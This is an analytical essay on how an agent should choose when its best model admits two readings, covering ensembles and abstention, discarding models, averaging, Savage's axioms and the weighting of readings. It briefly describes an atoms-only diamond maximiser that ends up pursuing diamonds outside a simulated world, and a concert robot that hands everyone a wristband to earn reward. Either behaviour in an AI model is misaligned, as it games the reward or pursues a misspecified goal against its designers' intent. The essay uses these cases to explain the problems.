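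Averaging doesn't remove that problem either. Two ensembles drawn at random from the same Rashomon set can give opposite answers when a case is close. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) addresses this by having the ensemble abstain unless the most common answer among its models has a statistically significant majority. With ten models, two possible answers and the usual 5% threshold, a standard two-sided test would accept a nine-to-one split and reject eight to two. The probability that the ensemble gives an answer other than the one training most often produces is at most 5%. This guarantees only consistency. In the loan example, all three models wrongly predict that applicant 6 will repay, so voting would not reveal the error.

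Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, measured how many errors slip through in this way. Their system sends a case to a human reviewer when a consistency score is too low:

score = |average prediction − ½| − average change in the models' predictions when the input shifts slightly

Suppose the models give a case an average probability of 0.9, and a small disturbance changes their predictions by 0.05 on average. The score is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, which is above a threshold of 0.25, so the system accepts the prediction. An average of 0.6 with the same variability scores 0.05, so the case goes to the reviewer.

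On a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single BERT model failed to flag about 40% of its errors. An ensemble of three models missed about 25% and an ensemble of a hundred missed about 15%, though adding models beyond about ten made little difference. Reviewing the flagged cases takes people's time. Banerjee and colleagues capped the share of cases sent for review at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, which allows roughly a third of all cases on this task. They assume the reviewer is always right, so the benefit would be smaller with real reviewers.

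The method in the last row of the table is more ambitious. If two models give substantially different probabilities for the same group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about the group as a whole, and recorded outcomes can show which. Suppose model 1 predicts that 70% of a group of borrowers will repay, model 2 predicts 40%, the average across all the models is 55%, and 50% actually repaid. Model 1 is further off, so the method corrects it. The correction is a weighted mix of model 1's distance from the outcomes (20 points too high) and its distance from the average (15 points too high). With equal weights, model 1's prediction drops by 17.5 points to 52.5%. The method keeps the change only if it reduces the model's error on the validation cases, then moves to the next pair.

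Haghighat and colleagues count two models as disagreeing about a case when their probabilities differ by more than five points. By that measure, editing removed between 90.5% and 99.8% of the disagreement, and its accuracy ranged from 0.73% below that of averaging to 2.58% above it. On these figures, editing produces the most agreement of the four methods and loses little accuracy. Like abstention, however, it relies on disagreement to find mistakes, so it misses those the models share. The researchers had to add a separate step that compares each model with outcomes for similar cases.

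Editing also requires observed outcomes, which limits its use for an agent with an underdetermined model. A bank learns who repaid, but if the records needed to tell Eva from her twin do not exist, the agent cannot show that either reading is wrong. Moving the readings towards their average would then create agreement without evidence. Where the agent can observe outcomes, an intervention that distinguishes between the models may be more useful than any rule for combining them.

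### From predictions to acts

Averaging an ensemble is the closest match to any of the responses open to an agent, since it combines the interpretations with equal weights. But the result depends on how the models are collected. TreeFarms counts every good tree once, whereas retraining returns some kinds of tree far more often than others, so the same contested case can get a 60–40 split from one method and an 80–20 split from the other. Like the 0.503 and 0.496 in de Blanc's corridor, these splits are not credences. Developers who average reward models, the learned scores they use to train other AI systems, have the same problem.

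Picking one model resembles discarding but is milder. A developer who keeps A and drops B and C still has a model as credible as the ones dropped, whereas an agent that discards M gives up a model with a credence of 0.9 for one with 0.1. Abstention is closer to discarding M, because the system gives up its best predictor and leaves the decision to someone else, though only in contested cases. Abstention is also the cautious remedy, but it is cautious in a different way from maximin. An ensemble abstains because its models disagree, even if a mistake would be trivial. Maximin depends on how bad the outcomes are, and can recommend a bold act if the outcome is tolerable under the worst interpretation.

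Accuracy counts every error the same, but an agent with a utility function would almost never do so. Models A and C in the loan example are both right about seven applicants. Suppose a lender earns 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 5 on each default. If it follows A, it makes four loans, three of which are repaid, and ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. If it follows C, it makes eight loans, five of which are repaid, and ends up with 5 − 15 = −10. A charity that values each repaid loan at 5 and loses 1 on each default would get 14 by following A and 22 by following C. The lender should therefore prefer A and the charity should prefer C, even though the models are equally accurate. A Rashomon set built around either one's utilities would have different members from one built around accuracy.

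Models that make nearly the same predictions can still lead to different decisions. If a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20%, a model that gives 21% supports treatment and one that gives 19% does not. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) therefore presents a method for editing pairs of models until they approximately agree on both the prediction and the best act for each person. Unlike the other remedies, this method requires the decision-maker's losses as an input.

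When places are scarce, there can be many equally good ways to allocate them that a set of similarly good models never produces. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, simulated a hospital with places for only some of the patients who qualify for a care programme. There are about 2 × 10¹⁹ equally good ways to choose 25 people out of 100 so that exactly 21 come from the 50 who qualify. The researchers used four methods to sample hundreds of nearly equally good models, and gave the places to the patients each model ranked highest. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any model. Any two of these selections treated a given patient alike about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn from all the equally good ones.

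A set of models selected for accuracy can therefore leave out acts that would have been just as good, and averaging those models does not recover them. Jain and colleagues also tried a partial lottery, which gave three quarters of the places to the patients a single model ranked highest and drew the rest from those ranked just below. In their reported results with places for a quarter or half of the patients, the share of places going to qualified patients fell by at most about two percentage points. They object to relying on one good model everywhere because it shuts out the same people each time. They reject the common complaint that using one is arbitrary, since the model serves the decision-maker's purpose.

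In Eva's case, a vote between the two readings is tied, so a selective ensemble would abstain. But the vote doesn't include how much a full dose to x achieves, which is 100 on one reading and −20 on the other. Averaging and maximin disagree because of those two numbers.

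## Discarding the model

An agent with two interpretations of its best model can refuse to use the model at all. This refusal could mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of rejection

The most drastic response is to give the underdetermined model, M, zero credence. In Eva's case, the agent's credence in N rises from 0.1 to 1, and it picks act c, the best act according to N. This is permanent for an agent that learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences in light of evidence. The rule multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero. Even if the agent later found a record showing that Eva is x, it could not go back to M.

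The agent could instead suspend M, keeping its credence at 0.9 but leaving it out of the calculation until something settles who Eva is. It would also pick c today, but would switch to a if it found the record. Some theories of learning similarly renormalise the other credences while a predictor makes no prediction. Suspending M differs from disbelieving it in how the agent should bet. If a ticket pays 100 when M is true, whichever twin is Eva, an agent that has suspended M should pay up to 90 for it, and an agent with zero credence in M should pay nothing. Never having thought of M is different from both. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, observes that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when its choices ignore both what it would get if the event happened and what it would get if it didn't. An agent that gives M zero credence still cares a great deal about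 what it gets if M is false.

Dropping one reading and keeping the model is a much smaller step. It makes sense when the reading is faulty, for instance when the translation rule has supplied all the structure. Eva's readings have no such fault, and which one is dropped would determine what the agent picks. It picks a without reading 2 and c without reading 1.

Finally, the agent can decline to act, but doing nothing also has consequences, so it belongs in the table with the other acts. Suppose leaving both twins untreated is worth 0 under N and on both readings of M. Giving each twin half a dose is worth 20 under N and 30 on either reading of M, so the agent should prefer half doses to doing nothing, however unsure it is about Eva. Declining makes sense only if it brings a further benefit, such as time to look for the record.

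### What it costs to act on N alone

Zero credence and suspension both lead to act c for as long as the ambiguity lasts. If M is true and Eva is x, act c yields 0 and act a yields 100. If M is true and Eva is y, c yields 60, and no other act does better. With even weights on the two readings, c has an expected value of 30 and a has an expected value of 40, so discarding M loses 10 if M is true. If N is true, c beats a by 50 to 10. The overall expected loss from discarding M is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

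That loss is small only because the best act on N also happens to have a high value on one reading of M. Add a fifth act, e, which gives both twins an experimental drug. On M, the drug harms Eva whichever twin she is, so e is worth −50 on both readings. On N, it is worth 60. An agent that discards M picks e, although its own credences give e an expected value of 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 60 = −39 on either reading. M is ambiguous about who Eva is but not about the value of e, so an agent that discards M also loses information that the ambiguity doesn't affect.

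### The argument for discarding

The case for discarding an underdetermined model has three premises. An agent should give credence to a hypothesis only if it makes definite predictions that come true. A hypothesis that would fit any evidence explains nothing. A model that assigns no definite value to acts cannot guide a choice. All three are plausible in general, but it is less clear that they count against a model that predicts every observation and is ambiguous only about what the agent values.

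Bayes' rule gives the premise about predictions a precise form. After some evidence,

credence in M / credence in N = (old credence in M / old credence in N) × (probability of the evidence on M / probability of the evidence on N)

If the agent began with equal credences in M and N, and M made the evidence nine times as probable as N did, its credences are now 0.9 in M and 0.1 in N. The readings don't appear in the formula because they agree about every observation. So M meets the premise in full, and lowering the agent's credence in M because M is ambiguous would penalise it for something no observation bears on.

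The same formula penalizes hypotheses that fit everything. A hypothesis that treats all sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/1,024, while one that predicts ten heads gives that sequence a probability of 1. If ten heads come up, the odds shift by a factor of 1,024 towards the second hypothesis. A model that has predicted every observation perfectly has made predictions as specific as they can be, so it avoids this penalty. If a translation from the model into the agent's goals is loose enough to fit anything, that is a reason to drop the translation rather than the model.

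The premise about guidance is the most serious of the three. It applies fully to an example in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. The example involves AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards. Someone who wants AIXI to make diamonds instead of collecting rewards needs to find the diamonds in these programs. The agent can compare a program's output with its webcam data, but there is no general rule for working out what the program's internal states represent. Even a program that models every atom in the world accurately could provide no count of diamonds.

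M is much less opaque. It limits the value of act a to 100 or −20, and it ranks half a dose each above both doing nothing and the experimental drug. Even for a completely opaque model, the premise shows only that the model cannot rank the acts. An agent that discards the model goes further and ranks them using a model it thinks is probably false.

### A universe of classical atoms

Arbital also describes an agent for which this goes badly wrong. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To make sure the agent can always count diamond, they allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, with carbon as a basic type of object, so every hypothesis has exactly one reading.

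The real universe is not made of classical atoms, so the agent soon sees experimental results that its hypotheses explain poorly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. It isn't obvious what it would do in practice, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here. Even if an agent open to other kinds of physics would give this hypothesis a credence of one in a million, the atoms-only agent would give up a million tonnes of diamond in a quantum universe for one extra grain outside the computer.

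One can describe this agent as certain that quantum universes don't exist, or as indifferent to everything that happens in them. The two descriptions predict the same choices. Let Z be the hypothesis in question, p the agent's credence in it, k a constant utility that the agent assigns to every outcome if Z is true, and V(g) the expected utility of act g if Z is false. Then

EU(g) = p·k + (1 − p)·V(g)

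The term p·k is the same for every act, and multiplying V(g) by 1 − p doesn't change the order of the acts as long as p is below 1. The agent therefore ranks acts by V(g), as it would if p were 0. In Eva's case, setting every value under M to 0 gives expected utilities of 1, 2, 5 and 1.5 for a, b, c and d. These are a tenth of the values under N, and c still comes first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, propose using this equivalence to make an AI system behave as if some event could never happen. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is sure of tails. The method requires that the agent cannot affect the probability of the event. If it can, and the fixed reward is low, it will work to prevent the event, whereas an agent that thinks the event is impossible has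 no reason to. To show what such influence can lead to, they describe a robot that checks ages at a concert and gives everybody a wristband, because it will later earn reward by serving drinks to people who have one. No act can change the laws of physics or whether M is true, so the equivalence holds for the atoms-only agent and for Eva's agent.

Economists know that the same fact makes beliefs hard to measure. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives the example of a political expert who thinks that a certain candidate will win, but considers this such a disaster that no payoff would matter afterwards. The expert will bet on the candidate losing, so anyone who infers the expert's beliefs from these bets will get them backwards. Choices alone cannot show whether an event is what Baccelli calls cognitively null (the agent gives it no probability) or conatively null (nothing would matter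 to the agent if it happened).

Behaving as if M were false is reasonable if nothing is at stake in M. For example, suppose a person values only the happiness of ghosts. If the most credible model contains no ghosts, every act has the same value under it, so the person should act for the sake of the unlikely worlds that have some. Maximizing expected utility already leads to this choice, without discarding the model. In Eva's case, however, a great deal is at stake on both readings of M, and the agent can't tell which act secures it. Discarding M because of that uncertainty would mean acting as if nothing in M mattered.

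An agent could make the same mistake over much smaller ambiguities. A sensible diamond-maker that learned about nuclei would identify carbon atoms as those with six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem, partly because it raises borderline cases. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so "carbon" can be read to include or exclude it. An agent that discarded every model with more than one reading would have to give up nuclear physics over this, even though the two readings agree about practically every diamond. Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities.

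Christiano objected, in a comment on Arbital's page, that the problem comes from the toy example, which makes it tempting to write the goal directly in terms of one fixed physics. An agent that learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method again when its model of physics changed. He accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought this a strange way to describe it. His objection is a good argument against building the atoms-only agent, but a weaker defense of discarding the model, because an agent could learn its goal from experience, still have two candidates for what the goal refers to, and then discard the model that contains both.

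### When an agent should abandon a model

The case for rejecting a model is strongest when its predictions have failed. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) describes an investor who relies on an economic model that makes a financial crisis very unlikely. When a crisis happens, Bayes' rule requires the investor to update within the model, but the investor might reasonably suspect that the model was wrong from the start and look for another.

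In Ortoleva's account, the agent has a list of possible priors (probability distributions over the states of the world), a credence in each, and a threshold ε. It starts by using only the prior it finds most credible. When it learns that an event A has happened, it checks A's probability under that prior. If the probability was above ε, the agent keeps the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it was ε or lower, the agent reconsiders the whole list. It multiplies its credence in each prior by A's probability under that prior, then adopts the prior with the highest product and updates it on A.

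Suppose the investor has a credence of 0.9 in a calm model, which gives a crash a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 in a turbulent model, which gives it 0.05. The threshold is 0.01, so the calm model fails the test after a crash. Multiplying each model's credence by the probability it gave the crash yields 0.0009 for the calm model and 0.005 for the turbulent one. The investor therefore switches entirely to the turbulent model, whereas a Bayesian using both would give it a credence of about 85%. If the turbulent model had given the crash a probability of only 0.002, its product would have been 0.0002, and the investor would have gone back to the calm model. A model that fails the test is thus replaced only if a rival gave the event a high enough probability to make up for its lower initial credence. This is a sensible safeguard, since any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability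 below one in a million, and seeing it is no reason to doubt the coin.

The rule gives up a principle called dynamic consistency. If two acts differ only in what they pay after a crash, an investor who prefers one of them beforehand should still prefer it once the crash has happened. Ortoleva replaces this principle with a different requirement. If the agent would be certain of B on learning A, certain of C on learning B, and certain of A on learning C, then it must have the same preferences after learning any of the three. He proves that, given standard assumptions about preferences, the threshold rule describes exactly the agents who meet this requirement, and that ε can be zero exactly when they are also dynamically consistent.

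If an agent breaks Bayes' rule, someone could sell it a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that the losses are small if the agent rarely breaks the rule to change models. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) proves that other ways of updating can even do better than Bayes' rule when the agent's models are misspecified. People also seem inclined to rely on one model at a time. In the experiments in *Weighting Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), the most common way of handling competing models was to give full weight to the one that fitted the data best.

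None of this supports discarding M for its ambiguity. The threshold test depends on the probability that M assigned to what the agent observed, which is the same on both readings. Even if M failed the test, N would replace it only if N had assigned the event more than nine times the probability that M did. *Hypothesis Testing and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ortoleva 2014) extends the rule to agents who use a set of priors. Such an agent reconsiders its priors as soon as a single one fails the test. This is a harsh test for a set in which one prior predicted the event well and another did not, but it makes no difference to Eva's two readings, which pass or fail together.

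If the agent had started with a model on which Eva had no twin and then met the second girl, the model's prediction would have failed, and the agent would have good reason to replace it with M. But an agent that believed in the twins all along, and has only now noticed that "Eva" could mean either of them, has learned nothing that N predicted better than M did.

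## Averaging over the readings

An agent that keeps M still has to turn two columns of values into one. Averaging does this by giving each reading a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and choosing the act g with the highest value of

V(g) = w₁·V₁(g) + w₂·V₂(g) + … + wₙ·Vₙ(g)

where Vᵢ(g) is the act's value on reading i and wᵢ is the weight of that reading. For Eva, the values are those in the last two columns of the original table, which already include N. With even weights, a full dose to x (act a) is worth (91 − 17)/2 = 37. The large dose to x and small one to y (d) is worth 35.25, the full dose to y (c) is worth 32, and half a dose each (b) is worth 29.

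If reading 1 has weight w instead, the four values are

a: 108w − 17
b: 29
c: 59 − 54w
d: 58.5w + 6

Acts a and c tie when w is 76/162, or about 0.47, where each is worth 33.7. Above that weight a is best, and below it c is best. Act d comes closest to being best at the tie, where it is worth 33.4, and b is never worth more than 29, so an averaging agent picks neither at any weight. The agent only needs to know which side of 0.47 the weight falls on, and a mistake near the threshold loses little value. If the weight should be 0.45, choosing a instead of c loses about 3.

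### Savage's axioms

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains in detail. Savage started from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Eva's agent faces three states: M with Eva as x, M with Eva as y, and N. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms chooses as if it gave each state a probability and maximised expected utility. Its preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities too except for the choice of zero and unit.

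| Axiom | What it asks of Eva's agent |
|---|---|
| P1, ordering | It can compare any two acts, and if it prefers a to d and d to b, it prefers a to b. |
| P2, separability | If two treatments have the same effect as each other when Eva is y, its preference between them does not depend on what that effect is. |
| P3, state neutrality | If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so in every state it considers possible. |
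| P4, comparing likelihoods | If it would rather win 10 dollars if Eva is x than win 10 dollars if she is y, it would also rather win 1,000 dollars on x. |
| P5, non-triviality | It is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6, small chances | However bad an outcome is, adding a small enough chance of it does not reverse a preference. |

P1 already rules out an agent that calls a and c incomparable because each is better on one reading. People who make Ellsberg's choices violate P2. P5 is trivial here, and the agent can meet P6 by imagining coin tosses that split each state into events as improbable as it likes.

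Savage defended P2 and P3 with the sure-thing principle. His example, quoted by Baccelli and Hartmann in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), is a businessman considering a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, given P1, each of the two axioms is equivalent to a version of this case-by-case reasoning. In the version for P3, each case settles the outcome completely, while in the version for P2 a case may settle only part of it, as when the agent learns that M is true but not who Eva is.

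Case-by-case reasoning alone can't settle the choice between Eva's treatments, since none of the four is best in every state. The choice comes from all six axioms together, and they don't fix the weight w. An agent with w = 0.1 and an agent with w = 0.9 both satisfy them, but one picks c and the other a. The probabilities in the theorem also need not match the agent's beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, an agent's preferences could fit the axioms yet have little to do with its actual beliefs and desires.

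The axioms also have problems. P3 is plausible only if outcomes include everything that matters. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". Similarly, "x recovers" is far better news if x is Eva, so the agent should use outcomes such as "Eva recovers after x gets the drug". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every act, meaning every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One such act produces "Eva recovers after x gets the drug" in the state where Eva is y and only x gets the drug, which makes no sense as something an agent could do.

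The sure-thing principle also assumes that acts don't influence which state is true. A smoker who reasons "whether I die young or live long, I would rather smoke" ignores the effect of smoking on how long people live. Eva's agent could make the same mistake if the ward started using the name "Eva" for whichever girl got the full dose. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this by making the weights depend on the act:

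V(g) = P(reading 1 given g)·V₁(g) + P(reading 2 given g)·V₂(g)

If the full dose settles the name, a is worth 91 and c is worth 59. The drawback is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two possibilities is more likely.

### Where the weights come from

The obvious weights for Eva are equal, because nothing favours either twin. This applies the principle of indifference, which requires equal belief in possibilities when there are no grounds for preferring any of them. But the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, recalls an example from John Maynard Keynes in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. France has a probability of 1/3 if the three countries are counted separately, but 1/2 if Ireland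 and Great Britain are counted together as the British Isles.

The same thing can happen with Eva. Suppose y could be the girl in the instruction because of either her birth certificate or her hospital bracelet, and the agent counts these as two readings with the same values. If it weights the three readings equally, the agent gives a weight of 1/3 to Eva being x, below the threshold of 0.47. Act c is now worth 41 and act a 19, although nothing about the twins or the drug has changed.

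An agent could merge readings that give every act the same value. That would restore the even split, but the weights would then depend on which acts are available. If someone added a treatment that worked only for the girl with the right bracelet, the agent would count the two readings separately again and switch from a to c, even if it would not choose the new treatment.

Looking for the natural way to count does not help in a case Norton describes, where the two descriptions are perfectly symmetric. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. Spreading belief evenly over that range gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine. The ratio of wine to water lies in the same range, and spreading belief evenly over its values gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more wine. Norton concludes that indifference is sound and that the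 mistake is to represent complete ignorance by probabilities. Someone completely ignorant about the man's country should believe "France", "Ireland" and "France or Ireland" to the same degree, but the probabilities of all three can be equal only if they are zero. If he is right, an agent completely ignorant about its readings has no weights to average with.

But the agent isn't completely ignorant about Eva. It knows that there are two girls, and swapping x and y would leave everything it knows about the name unchanged. Norton accepts a principle that ignorance should stay the same when symmetric descriptions are swapped, which for probabilities means giving each girl a half chance of being Eva. This argument relies on the swap rather than on counting, so the bracelet doesn't affect it. But the agent must judge that differences between the twins, such as their hospitals, have no bearing on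 who Eva is. Norton is wary of such judgements. He criticises an argument that treats two people as equally ignorant about a length of time when one measures it in minutes and the other in seconds. His objection is that both know the number of seconds is sixty times the number of minutes.

*How to be indifferent* defends the principle more broadly. Philosophers already disagree about whether a body of evidence always determines a single rational set of credences. The paper treats the choice between ways of counting as an instance of that dispute, with a reply for each side. If evidence can permit several sets of credences, it may also permit several ways of counting, so both a and c could be rational choices for Eva's agent. If evidence always determines a single set, one way of counting is correct, and the agent still has to find it.

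The weights could also come from simplicity. A common method gives a hypothesis the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes K by at most a constant. This is tolerable for prediction, because the number of mistakes the agent can make also changes only by a constant. When the agent must choose between readings, however, a one-bit difference in length can determine what it picks. If reading 1 takes one bit more than reading 2 in some language, its weight is 1/3 and the agent picks c. If it takes one bit less in another language, its weight is 2/3 and the agent picks a.

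*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can go for the idealised agent AIXI, which weights its hypotheses this way. The paper constructs a language that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. When the construction's adjustable parameter ε is 0.01, the agent gives this world a weight of about 99% and expects at most about 0.0099 from leaving the routine, so it stays in any routine from which it expects more than 0.01. In a task that rewards predicting the digits of a binary sequence, such an agent might get only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

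As long as the agent follows the routine, evidence never corrects the weight of this world, because this world predicts exactly what the ordinary worlds predict. A single departure from the routine would provide the evidence to correct that weight. The weights on an underdetermined model's readings can be harder to correct, since the readings may predict the same observations whatever the agent does.

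The language in this example is contrived, but allowing only languages that are easy to translate to and from a standard one may not exclude it. With ε = 0.01, the program that runs the standard language inside the bad one takes only seven bits, and the program for the other direction is also short if the routine is simple, such as doing nothing. The restriction also requires someone to choose the standard language. Leike and Hutter mention an attempt to avoid that choice by ranking languages according to how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable ranking of the required kind exists.

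An agent could instead average over the languages. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a predictor that gives a weight to every universal machine (a language that can express all programs) and mixes their predictions. He proves that the priors one can get this way are exactly those one can get by choosing a single machine, so the agent still has to choose, now among weights over languages. For prediction, data can make up for a poor choice. If the mixture gives the true source of the data a weight of about one in a million, its total excess error stays below about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per sequence over a thousand sequences. But data can't make up for a poor choice of weights between two readings that make the same predictions.

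Savage derived the weights from the agent's preferences. This guarantees that an agent satisfying the axioms has weights, but an agent still deciding how to rank a and c can't use that ranking to find them. In practice, partial evidence may be enough. An agent with some reason to think that Eva is x may be unable to choose between weights of 0.6 and 0.8, but it should pick a in either case.

### Comparing values across readings

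Averaging also assumes that a unit of value on one reading equals a unit on another. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so nothing makes the units match if each reading has its own function. The table leaves out N and shows the average of the two readings of M with equal weights, first unchanged and then after three changes.

| Values | a | b | c | d | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
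| Original | 40 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 | a |
| Values on reading 2 doubled | 30 | 45 | 60 | 40 | c |
| Each reading rescaled so that its worst act is 0 and its best is 1 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.500 | 0.506 | d |
| Rescaled in the same way, with the experimental drug (e) also available | 0.636 | 0.630 | 0.667 | 0.650 | c |

Doubling every value on reading 2 preserves the order of the acts on that reading, but it has the same effect on the average as doubling the reading's weight relative to reading 1. Preferences determine only the product of weight and value, since a weight of 0.5 on a value of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.25 on a value of 200. Savage's theorem yields unique probabilities because it assumes that outcomes have the same utility in every state. The choice of zero doesn't affect how averaging ranks the acts, because adding 1,000 to every value on one reading raises every act's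 average by the same amount. It could, however, change which act is best under maximin.

Rescaling each reading from 0 to 1 can make the best act depend on an irrelevant option, as the last two rows show. The experimental drug is worth −50 on both readings, so no sensible agent would choose it, but adding it to the list stretches the two scales by different proportions and changes the best act from d to c.

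A better reply in Eva's case is that both columns measure her health, and a full recovery is worth as much to her whether she turns out to be x or y. Two outcomes that mean the same on both readings, such as a full recovery and no change, are enough to fix the zero and the unit, so doubling one column would be an error.

Averaging works less well when the readings disagree about what is valuable. Suppose an organisation has to reduce depression, which could mean reducing the number of people with a diagnosis or the severity of people's symptoms. Each reading ranks the available programmes, but neither determines how many diagnoses are worth one point on a severity scale. The organisation could ask the people who set the goal what trade they would accept. Their answer would supply a common scale, but it would be a new value judgement that neither reading contains. An agent might even prefer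 an outcome on one reading and reject it on the other. As Baccelli and Hartmann note, such preferences can satisfy Savage's P2 but not his P3, so his full theorem no longer applies.

### When no reading is correct

If the doctor who wrote "Eva" didn't know that there were two girls, there may be no fact for a credence of 0.5 to be about. In that case, Savage's method of measuring beliefs also stops working, because under P4 the agent chooses between winning a prize if Eva is x and winning it if she is y, and no one could ever determine whether the agent had won.

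Weights could still come from something other than credences. Williams describes indeterminacy using sharpenings, which are admissible ways of settling every borderline question and so resemble readings. A statement's degree of truth can then be the share of sharpenings on which it is true, and these degrees behave like probabilities. Suppose Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet and k is the degree to which he is Omega. With the values given earlier, investing is worth 200k − 100 and refusing is worth 100k − 90, so an averaging Alpha invests whenever k is above 0.1.

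Averaging has some appeal because it makes Alpha's choice depend on the size of the prize. If Alpha refused every offer, however large the fortune, he would be treating Omega as definitely another person, and if he always accepted, he would be treating Omega as definitely himself. But Williams thinks choosing by averaging is best understood as part of a theory on which truth comes in degrees, and many philosophers reject that theory. He prefers a rule that has Alpha choose arbitrarily. The counting problem also returns when there are infinitely many sharpenings, as one would expect in real cases, because "the share on which a statement is true" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure sets of them.

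The weights could also express how the agent divides its concern. If the instruction refers no more to one girl than to the other, the agent might give half its concern to each and add up the values accordingly, without pretending that there is an unknown fact about which girl is meant. But someone who cares about both girls may mind if one of them gets nothing. Averaging takes no account of that, and with even weights it still gives the whole dose to x.

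Sometimes an agent can avoid weighting the readings. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing hails on either reading. Likewise, if the agent tosses a coin to decide which twin gets the full dose, Eva has an even chance of getting it whichever twin she is. But because x's hospital has the stronger drug, the coin toss is worth 48 on reading 1 and 21 on reading 2. The agent therefore needs another rule to compare the toss with giving each twin half a dose.

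### The longer corridor

De Blanc's corridor raises all three difficulties in a case simple enough to calculate. The agent's goal is defined on a model with four squares, and its new model has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Call the map from new squares to old ones φ. For each new square s, φ gives a probability to each old square t, and the utility of s is

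U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s)·U₀(t)

where U₀ is the original utility function. De Blanc therefore averages over the old squares that a new square might correspond to.

He fitted φ together with a map ψ in the opposite direction. To predict a move in the new corridor using the old model, the agent translates its position with φ, makes the move in the old model and translates the result back with ψ. The better the maps, the closer this comes to the new model's own prediction. He measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

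D(p ‖ q) = Σ p·log(p/q)

which is zero when the approximation q equals the prediction p and large when q gives a low probability to something p expects. The fitting procedure looks for the maps that minimise

Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here T₀ and T₁ contain the old and new models' predictions about movement, A₀ and A₁ contain their predictions about what the agent sees, and the sums run over the moves left and right.

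The best map matched the new middle square to the old second square with weight 0.503 and to the old third with weight 0.496. The agent sees neither end from any of these squares, so its observations there can't favour one match over the other. The corridor also looks the same from both directions, which suggests that the small difference between the weights comes from the search, which started from random values and settled on several different solutions.

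The translation is also weakest at this square. If the agent moves right from the middle, the new model predicts the fourth square with certainty. Predicting through the old model instead gives the fourth square a probability of only about 0.36 and the right-hand end about 0.50. De Blanc says that translating a square into the old model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the result for the middle square, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

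The uncertain match made no difference to de Blanc's agent, but it matters in this variation, which is not in his paper. Suppose the old second square has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. The agent can either go to the new middle square for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of reaching the new second square and a 60% chance of ending up at the right-hand end. The map matches the new second square to the old second square with probability 1, to three figures.

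| Option | Middle is the old second square | Middle is the old third square | Weighted by the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| New middle square | 1 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 40% chance of new second square | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging chooses the middle square, at 0.503, over the gamble, at 0.4. Maximin chooses the gamble because it is worth 0.4 on either reading, while the middle square could be worth 0. Both readings use the original utilities of 0 and 1, so they share a scale. But the weights come from a fitting procedure, and since the corridor never existed, there may be no fact about which of its squares is really the new middle one.

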